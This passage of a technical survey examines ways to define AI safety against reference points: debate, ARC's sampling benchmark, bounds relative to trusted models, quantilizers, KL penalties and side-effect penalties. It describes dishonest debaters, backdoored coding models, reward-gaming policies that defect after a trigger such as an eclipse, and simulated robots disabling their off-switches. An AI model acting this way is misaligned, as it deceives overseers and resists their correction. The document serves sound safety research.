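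This makes efficiency easier to test, since an observer can try to beat the system. Efficiency is less useful for choosing an overseer, because the dangerous errors are the ones the AI program can predict and people can't.

### Whether debate meets the standard

Christiano hoped that debate might provide a universal overseer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each can point out the other's mistakes. He hoped that longer debates would dominate more complex programs, but he thought that practical versions of debate would need additional ideas.

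In 2020 Beth Barnes, working with Christiano, described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find. For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But it can't tell which, because no published method can find the factors in a reasonable time. If it has to pick one claim to challenge, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. Here the honest debater could present the quick test instead, but other questions may have no such shortcut. The judge can't reject every long argument, because many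 correct ones look the same.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to deal with this. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The estimator can give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, without having to find the error. The prover benefits only if it can tell which of these probabilities are too high or too low. The estimator's task is therefore roughly to be efficient relative to the prover.

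They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The argument about 1,000 ranges is not stable, because changing every 99.9% to 100% reverses the conclusion. The proof therefore helps only with questions that have a stable argument, and nobody knows how many important questions do. The result is also weaker than universality, since an honest debater can win without the judge learning everything the debaters know.

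### Explanations judged against random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now uses a reference point that doesn't require a judge. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) compares an explanation of a neural network with the obvious way of studying the network, running it on random inputs and averaging the results.

Sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent things go wrong, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and measuring it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who understood the network well enough to know about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

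ARC counts an explanation as good enough if an algorithm that uses it can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling for the same computing cost. If the budget allows $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, the requirement is

$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2 \cdot \text{variance of the output},$$

where the right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling. No human has to understand the explanation, which may be as long as the network itself. ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always exists, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

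An explanation could just state the average, like the bridge program with the typed-in figure. ARC's remedy is to test the explanation on randomly chosen variations of the question. There are too many variations for a short explanation to list all the answers, so the test handles hard-coded answers without requiring anyone's trust.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Without this condition, sampling alone would meet the standard. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the rule of thumb that an estimator must never assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. One of its examples is estimating an average over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, where each number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds 520 that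 count as +1 and 480 that count as −1. Sampling gives an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator with no reason to expect an imbalance elsewhere assumes that the unchecked numbers cancel out, so it divides the surplus of 40 by $2^{30}$ and gets about 0.00000004.

Matching sampling is easy when the event is very rare. With a budget of a million runs, an estimator that always outputs zero meets the standard for the catastrophe above, because its squared error is $10^{-36}$, while the expected squared error of sampling is $10^{-24}$. ARC expects that a mechanistic method that matches sampling in every case will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

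The successes so far are on random problems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies simple networks with random weights. Its method calculates how statistics such as averages and correlations change from layer to layer, without running the network. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With the computation needed for $N$ runs, it also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare events to within 30%, even when those probabilities were a hundred times smaller than $1/N$.

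These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes more time than sampling, because ARC made little effort to optimise it for real hardware. Comparing the two at equal resources therefore requires choosing whether to measure operations or time. The public contest described in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, which closed to entries in October 2026, limited both. Each entry could use about 2.2 trillion operations per network, roughly enough to run the network 65,000 times, and had at most 120 seconds.

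*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Trained networks are much harder because training can create complicated patterns that the method for random networks ignores, and ARC has not yet found a general way to account for them.

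ARC had also conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after $n$ runs is proportional to $1/n$, and the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep the corresponding sum finite. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is possible for several kinds of problem, but they also reported a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model had found. The counterexample refutes this stronger conjecture but not the matching sampling principle.

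Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he considers it very likely that a good explanation exists for whatever a network does, but he gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

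## Defining safety as closeness to a trusted model

It is hard to understand a model well enough to estimate its rare failures, but people may be able to limit those failures without understanding them. If they already trust some other model, they can require the new one to stay close to it. Suppose a new model $P$ is at most $c$ times as likely as the trusted reference $R$ to give any particular output $y$. Then for any set $B$ of bad outputs,

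$$\begin{aligned} P(B) &= \sum_{y \in B} P(y) \;\le\; \sum_{y \in B} c\,R(y) \\ &= c\,R(B). \end{aligned}$$

If $c$ is 20 and the reference outputs a working recipe for a nerve agent once in a million answers, the new model does so at most once in 50,000. The bound holds for every set $B$, so nobody has to list the bad outputs.

The limit of 20 times the reference's probability also applies to good outputs. If the reference would find a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, the new model finds it at most once in 50,000. A system that does nothing, which is a common baseline for measuring harm, would be useless as the reference because it gives every helpful answer a probability of zero, so the new model could never give one either.

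The bound multiplies over successive steps. If each reply in a conversation can be up to $c$ times as likely as under the reference, a sequence of $n$ replies can be up to $c^n$ times as likely. With $c = 20$, five replies give a factor of 3.2 million, so the bound no longer limits how often the model does something that the reference does once in a million conversations. To keep the factor at 20 over 1,000 steps, each step's limit would have to be about 1.003.

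### Results with and without one person's data

The best-known use of this bound is in privacy. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) showed that no useful database can meet this absolute standard.

Her example is the height of the radio presenter Terry Gross. Suppose Gross's height is a secret, but someone knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little on its own, but once women's average heights by nationality are published from a database, that person can work out Gross's height exactly.

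The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, turns this into a method that works for any useful database. Readers must be able to learn something from a useful database that they couldn't have predicted. Someone who already knows the database's answers can therefore use them as a key to encrypt a secret. Once the answers are published, any reader who has the encrypted message can decrypt it. Encryption can meet a similar standard because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas the intended reader of a database may also be the snooper.

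Gross loses her privacy in this example even if she isn't in the database, so leaving her out wouldn't have helped. Dwork therefore switched to a relative promise, that taking part makes little difference. A randomised method $K$ for answering questions is *$\varepsilon$-differentially private* if, for any two databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of results,

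$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D_2) \in S].$$

This is the bound above with $c = e^\varepsilon$, and it applies in both directions because either database can be $D_1$.

For example, a hospital could add random noise to the number of patients it reports with some illness. One patient changes the true number by at most 1. If the probability of each noise value falls by a factor of $e$ for every 10 patients further from zero, any reported number is at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, times as likely with a given patient's record as without it. If an insurer who reads the report would have a 2% chance of rejecting her without her record in the data, including it raises that chance to at most about 2.2%.

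For a group of $n$ patients, the factor grows to $e^{\varepsilon n}$, which is about 22,000 for 100 patients in this example. Dwork accepts this because the purpose of such a database is to reveal facts about large groups. The report may still harm the patient. If it shows the illness is common in her town, the insurer may raise everyone's premiums, but that would have happened even without her record.

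Machine unlearning makes a similar comparison after training. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may also have to remove the data's influence from a model. The reference is the model the company would have got by retraining from scratch without the data. Because training involves random choices, a strict definition requires every possible model to be as likely to result from unlearning as from retraining, within a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. A company that trained its model with differential privacy already meets this standard for any one person's data, without changing the model.

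A model retrained without the deleted data may still be able to provide the same information. If a company removes a bomb-making manual but fifty web pages repeat the instructions, the retrained model can still explain how to make the bomb. If the company's unlearned model matches the retrained one perfectly, it has unlearned the manual but is no safer. To prevent the model from explaining how to make bombs, the company would need a requirement about what the model can do, whatever data it learned from. People also want unlearning because retraining costs too much, so they can rarely afford to retrain a large model for comparison.

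### Models that never saw the book

American copyright law punishes copying but not coincidence. Two poets who independently write the same poem can each own the copyright in their own version. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, based a definition on this distinction. For each copyrighted work $C$, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to it. A model $p$ is *near access-free*, with an allowance of $k$ bits, if for every prompt $x$, output $y$ and work $C$,

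$$p(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

An allowance of 4.3 bits corresponds to $c = 20$. If the safe model has an astronomically small chance of reproducing a page of a novel, so does $p$. Both models may copy the page if the user pastes it into the prompt and asks for it back. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes copyrighted text into it.

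Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then give each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model recites a poem from its own half of the data 50% of the time, and the two models are otherwise identical. Neither model recites the other's poem, so the lower probability is zero for both poems, and the combined model never recites either. Every other output is twice as likely as under either original model, which corresponds to an allowance of one bit.

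Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that the same construction can fail completely. Suppose the training method stores every work with a description of its ideas, and the model outputs the work whenever a prompt matches that description. A user asks for rhyming advice about making your way in life, which happens to match the description of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The model trained on the book outputs it with certainty. The model that never saw the book gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The book is therefore the only text that both models could output, so the combined model always outputs it. Vyas and colleagues' theorem still holds, because the allowance it guarantees depends on the prompt and is very large for this one.

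A small fixed allowance doesn't prevent copying either, because the leaks add up over many prompts. Suppose a user asks for a book one binary digit at a time, and the model gives the right digit 55% of the time. Each answer is at most 1.1 times as likely as under a fair coin flip, which contains no information about the book. But if the user asks for the same digit 1,000 times, the majority answer will be right about 99.9% of the time. Aloni Cohen proved that a user can recover an entire training set this way, however small the allowance.

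His alternative compares what a user ends up with after any number of prompts. It is named after the "clean rooms" in which engineers imitate a rival's product using only a description of what it does. Training is *$(\kappa, \beta)$-clean* if every user who would copy the work with probability at most $\beta$ in a clean room, where the model was trained without the work, copies it with probability at most $\kappa$ with the real model. This protects people who aren't trying to copy, and it excludes the two failures above.

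Differentially private training meets this definition if no copyrighted work has contributed to more than one item in the training data. In the simplest case, with $N$ copyrighted works behind the data, the guarantee is

$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\,\beta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 5$ and 200,000 works, $\kappa$ is about 30 million times $\beta$. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a clean-room risk of about 3 in a billion. Cohen puts this at about one in a million, but he seems to have left out the factor $e^5$. He guesses that a conscientious user can achieve a risk between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the toast requires a risk close to the lowest he thinks achievable.

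Aloni Cohen considers it hopeless to prepare data this carefully for training a large general model from scratch, although preparing tens of thousands of items for later fine-tuning seems feasible. Nobody, including the user, can check how careful a user is. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule, that the provider should pay for copying if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts can establish this by examining the data, without imagining another model.

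Near access-freeness also faces a legal objection, which Aloni Cohen attributes to Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann. Someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere, so a court may not care how a hypothetical model would have behaved.

### When nobody knows which model is safe

For most dangers, nobody can build a safe model by leaving out a particular book. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some of a group of models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks one of $k$ models at random and draws an output from it. It then calculates how likely each of the $k$ models was to give that output, and accepts the output with probability

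$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

If the method has accepted no output after $R$ attempts, it declines to answer. The chance of a bad output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the safest $s$ models.

Suppose two coding models each write a hidden backdoor into one program in a million, and a third does so in half of its programs. Someone who picks a model at random gets a backdoor about one time in six. With $s = 2$ and $R = 20$, the algorithm delivers one at most once in 50,000 requests. It does this without inspecting the code, by rejecting programs that only one model was likely to write. This matters because a backdoor can be impossible to find by inspection.

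How often the algorithm declines depends on how much the models overlap. Let $Z$ be the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to each output, summed over all outputs. The chance of getting no answer is $(1-Z)^R$. With $R = 20$, this is about 1% if $Z$ is 0.2 but 82% if $Z$ is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, presumably because there are so many ways to word the same answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers and excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for a given task. If the remaining models have nothing in common, however, this version gives an answer that only one of them would have given, whereas the original algorithm would decline.

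The method should work better against a backdoor in one company's model than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so fewer than $s$ models may be safe on those prompts.

### Sampling from the best of what people would do

A *quantilizer* applies the same bound to actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for goals that leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, a system that maximises profit will choose that plan.

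A quantilizer starts with the plans that trusted people would produce, ranks them by expected profit, and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains, this makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the people. If $D(a)$ is the probability that they choose plan $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability, then for any cost $h(a)$ that is never negative,

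$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a).$$

The expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted people, for any cost function. For a quantilizer that uses the top 5%, this factor is 20.

In this invented example, one human plan in a million would cause a crash that costs €10 billion, so the expected cost per plan is €10,000.

| Plans used | Average profit | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed average result |
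|---|---|---|---|
| All human plans | €50,000 | €10,000 | €40,000 |
| Top 5% | €300,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Top 1% | €500,000 | €1,000,000 | −€500,000 |

The top 5% has the best guarantee here, but this depends on the rate of crashes among human plans. If that rate were one in 100,000 instead, imitating people would lose €50,000 on average, and the guarantee for the top 5% would be a loss of €1.7 million.

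Taylor proved that a quantilizer gives the best possible guarantee when the stated goal may overlook harms but not unlimited benefits. Carey showed that if the overlooked harms are limited but the overlooked benefits are not, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee, and that if both are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot's stated goal was to lean forward, although the real aim was to travel far without falling. In all three tasks, the systems that maximised the stated goal did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. In the hopping task, a quantilizer using the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in a pinball game, the only task for which the theory gave them a guarantee.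 The guarantee assumes that a system samples exactly from the best demonstrations, but Carey's systems had to learn an approximation from a limited number of examples.

A quantilizer should choose a whole plan at once, because if it chooses each step separately, the factors multiply as they do for successive replies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but needs an assumption about how harms at different times are related.

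### Limiting the average instead of the maximum

Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and penalise the new model for moving away from it. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{R(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio that the earlier definitions cap. It is measured in *nats*. If no output is more than 20 times as likely under the new model as under the reference, the KL divergence is at most $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats.

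The reverse isn't true, because a model can spend its whole allowance on one kind of output. Suppose it raises the probability of an event from $r$ to $a$ and keeps everything else in proportion. The divergence is

$$a \ln\frac{a}{r} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-r}.$$

For $r = 10^{-6}$ and $a = 0.26$, the first term is about 3.24 and the second about −0.22, so the sum is roughly 3 nats. Under an allowance of that size, a one-in-a-million event can therefore stay that rare or rise to a probability of 26%.

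| Allowance | Highest probability if it caps every output | Highest probability if it limits the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.000003 | 0.095 |
| 3 nats | 0.00002 | 0.26 |
| 10 nats | 0.022 | 0.76 |

Vyas and colleagues also have a version of near access-freeness based on KL divergence, and they deal with this by requiring the logarithm of the ratio to be close to its average nearly always. The 3-nat example fails this condition because the logarithm is −0.3 about three-quarters of the time and 12.5 the rest of the time.

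In practice, developers often set a price for divergence instead of a fixed allowance. They maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where the reward is a score that predicts how much people would like the output. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy for this objective,

$$P(y) \;\propto\; R(y)\,e^{\,\text{reward}(y)/\beta}.$$

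*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. An output that the base model would never give stays impossible, but a high enough reward can make any other output likely. If all other outputs have equal rewards, a one-in-a-million output becomes as likely as the others combined once its reward is $13.8\beta$ higher than theirs.

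This is dangerous when the high reward is a mistake. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how much the danger depends on the size of the largest errors. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the chance that the base model gives an output whose reward is too high by at least $t$ is $1/t^2$. A new model could give such outputs with probability $100/t$, which raises its average reward by at least about 100. Its divergence from the base model is about 0.13 nats when $t$ is ten thousand, and less than 0.002 nats when $t$ is a million. In the second case, the new model behaves like the base model 99.99% of the time and is no more useful, despite its much higher average reward.

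Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can make the model as useful as anyone likes, if usefulness has no upper limit and large errors are sufficiently rare and unrelated to it. They examined two open reward models, and most of the evidence suggested that extreme rewards were rare enough. They also searched for strange texts with very high rewards. A model that produced the highest-reward text they found in 1% of its outputs would diverge from the trusted model by about 13 nats but raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

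This is weak evidence about other reward models. Kwa and colleagues could measure only the rewards, not the errors in them, and they think real errors probably do depend on how useful an output is. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed problem by capping the reward, though a capped reward can still be wrong.

### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted person

Even an exact limit on a model's divergence from a base model does little to restrict its divergence from the people the base model learned to imitate. Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. For example, suppose a nurse never gives a particular dangerous injection, and an imitator that has seen only some of her work gives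 it 1% of the time. The nurse's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A new model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the nurse, because it sometimes gives an injection that she never gives.

The problem is worst in new situations. Michael Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weights every explanation of a person's behaviour by the length of its program, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. One explanation is that the nurse always acts as she has so far. Another is that she acts this way until the first total eclipse over the hospital and then does whatever maximises a certain reward. Both explanations fit the evidence equally well until the eclipse, so the imitator can't rule out the second and can only give it less weight because its program is longer.

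If the second program is 200 bits longer, its weight is at least $2^{-200}$ times that of the first. A new model can therefore wait for the eclipse and then maximise reward for the rest of its existence, while diverging from the trusted model by a total of about 200 bits, or 139 nats. This is very little per action when spread over millions of actions. More training data hardly helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened, and simple new events keep happening.

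Michael Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of this in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and gave it a total KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and avoided the risk of a negative reply. The teacher used much of its allowance on the first few silences. Later silences used little of it, because the base model assigns a higher probability to empty replies after several have already appeared.

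The resulting teacher was clearly worse. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version. Real teachers probably stay silent like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, which is roughly the rate a 10-nat limit would suggest. Allowing longer conversations with the same total limit made the 20-nat teacher silent even more of the time, so a small average divergence per word provides little assurance of good behaviour. The experiment used only a few training runs and an old model, and silence is far from catastrophic. But it shows that a model can use a small divergence allowance to switch to a simple behaviour that its base model will then continue.

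Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, so a limit of 0.1 lets a one-in-a-million event reach a probability of about 10%, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability the action has under any still-plausible explanation of the trusted person's behavior, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the trusted person is to do something, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the person. The copyright method takes the lower of two probabilities for much the same reason, and consensus sampling averages the lowest few. Nobody yet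 knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

### What people need to know about the reference

As with the ideal party in cryptography, all these definitions are only as good as the reference. The safe model in the copyright definition was trained without one particular book but may still write libel. A base model trained on internet text has learned from the writing of criminals as well as doctors, so a model that stays close to it isn't necessarily safe.

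People also need to know how often the reference does rare, terrible things. Turning the bound into a number requires a definition of harm, even though the bound itself does not. To be 95% confident that the reference fails less than once in a million times, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Someone has to be able to recognise a failure, which may be impossible with a well-hidden backdoor. The trials must also resemble real use, because the failure rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence of the rate on questions from someone looking for a weakness.

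A bound on single outputs also does not prevent harm from many ordinary outputs combined. A model that writes hotel reviews exactly as honest guests do has a ratio of 1, but a million of its reviews under false names would ruin a booking site. Applying the bound to everything the model writes would prevent this, since no guest writes a million reviews. But it would also prevent useful work that no single person has time to do.

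Even a very low failure rate can produce many failures if a system answers enough questions. A trusted adviser who answers 50 questions a day and makes a disastrous mistake once in a million answers would make one about every 55 years. An AI system that is at most 20 times as likely to make such a mistake, but answers ten million questions a day, could make up to 200 a day.

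## Defining harm and side effects against what would have happened otherwise

A system that does nothing is useless as a trusted model, but it makes more sense as a baseline for damage. People can find out what a robot has done to a room by comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

This comparison helps designers who can't list everything an AI system should leave alone. Suppose they reward a robot for carrying a box across a room quickly. A vase stands on the shortest route, and since the reward takes no account of vases, the robot knocks it over. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains lamps, cables and a sleeping cat. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalise any departure from a baseline state of the world. At each step the robot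 receives

$$r - \beta\, d(s; s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state of the world, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between them and $\beta$ is a weight.

Giving side effects a weighted penalty still allows those that the task needs. A ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. Suppose instead that the robot loses 5 points for breaking something, loses 1 point for the time it takes to walk round a vase, and gains 50 points for making an omelette. It would then walk round the vase and break the eggs. But if it lost 8 points for walking round the vase, it would break the vase.

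### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the robot began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be by now if the robot had never acted. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third, *stepwise inaction*, the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action.

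Krakovna and colleagues compared the three in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the robot crosses the room to reach a goal. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot is rewarded for taking the vase off.

An example with invented scores shows what goes wrong. Each task earns 10 points and lasts 10 steps. Anything left on the belt is eaten by the customer or broken, and so counts as gone, for the last 6 steps. The robot loses a point for every step in which the sushi or vase is intact in one of the two worlds and gone in the other. If it puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks one step later than it otherwise would have. With stepwise inaction, the robot loses points when it acts, for all the later steps that its action changes.

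| Baseline | Leave the sushi | Remove the sushi | Keep the vase safe | Put the vase back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 4 | **10** | **10** | 5 |
| Inaction from the start | **10** | 4 | 4 | **9** |
| Inaction at each step | **10** | 4 | **4** | −1 |

If the robot is penalized for departures from the starting state, it takes away the customer's dinner, because the customer would change that state by eating it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the robot never acted, it leaves the dinner alone but destroys the vase after collecting the reward for saving it. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalized at every step in which the vase stays whole. Stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, avoids both mistakes, because the robot is penalized for the rescue only once and would be penalized again for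 breaking the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with most ways of measuring distance, although they tuned the weight $\beta$ separately for each combination. Robots with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Adding a penalty with the wrong baseline could reduce these scores to zero.

Turner and colleagues explain the difference by the assumptions behind each baseline. The starting state is a good baseline if the world is already as people want it. Inaction from the start is a good baseline if events already under way will make it so. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep responding to what the robot does.

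### Measuring the distance

The distance measure matters as well as the baseline. One obvious measure, whether the robot could still get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty as soon as the robot breaks one vase, so breaking ninety-nine more adds no further penalty.

*Relative reachability* instead counts how many possible states the robot has put out of reach. Let $R(s;x)$ be how easily the robot can get from state $s$ to state $x$. It is 1 if the robot is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually somewhat lower the longer the journey. Over the set $S$ of all states, the distance is

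$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose a room has three vases, each either intact or broken, and it doesn't matter how long the robot takes to reach an arrangement. With all three intact, the robot can bring about any of eight arrangements. Breaking one vase leaves four, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one, so the distance is 0.875.

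Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. The designer chooses some extra goals, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the robot could still expect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be doing nothing. The robot receives

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

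For example, suppose the robot could earn 10 points for each of two extra goals if it did nothing now. An action that changes these figures to 6 and 13 shifts them by 4 and 3, so its penalty before weighting is 7/20, or 0.35. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the weight used in the experiments, an action worth 1 point is worth about 0.77 after the penalty.

The extra goals needn't include anything the designer cares about. Breaking equipment makes almost any goal that involves it harder to achieve, so a random sample of goals may be enough to detect the damage. In one of Turner and colleagues' simulations, five random goals were enough.

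They tested their method in five such worlds. The robot had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. They then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | What the robot did wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Wedged the crate, bumped into the person, disabled the switch |
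| Full method, with stepwise inaction | Nothing |
| Starting state as baseline | Blocked the pallet, disabled the switch |
| Inaction from the start as baseline | Put the vase back |
| Penalty only for losses of ability | Disabled the switch |
| Comparison only one step ahead | Disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability, with inaction from the start | Put the vase back, disabled the switch |

The robot blocked the pallet and put the vase back because of the baseline, but the failures with the off-switch have more to do with how the robot measures change. A robot that avoids being switched off can pursue more goals than one that is off, so penalising only losses in this ability doesn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise gains as well, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this also discourages useful improvements.

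Looking one step ahead isn't enough either. Suppose an extra goal gives one point for every step the robot stays on, and each step counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is only 1. If the robot instead compares disabling the switch with being switched off, the penalty is 250.

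*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses shutdown differently, by scoring each action on how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates. The system therefore gains nothing by actually resisting an update. In navigation puzzles and coding tasks, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came.

### What it means to do nothing

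Stepwise inaction did best in these tests, but the tests were tiny worlds built to expose particular mistakes, and doing nothing was harmless in them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car driving itself along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The car would then get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to find an equivalent for every other task.

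*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for agents that can hand any decision to a person. The baseline is how well things would go if the agent handed over every decision. On the winding road, this means comparing the car with a human driver instead of with an empty driver's seat. This is a standard for judging overall performance, not for detecting side effects, and it is low wherever people are bad at the task.

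The designer must also choose the weight on the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions, and adjusts the weight while the system runs to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer then sets a fixed limit on that rate, which people can discuss, instead of a weight that is hard to interpret. People still have to decide which outcomes are undesirable and how many they will tolerate.

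### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

The penalties above apply to changes in the world whether or not anyone minds them, while harm concerns how a particular person fares. The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the *counterfactual comparative account*, says that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

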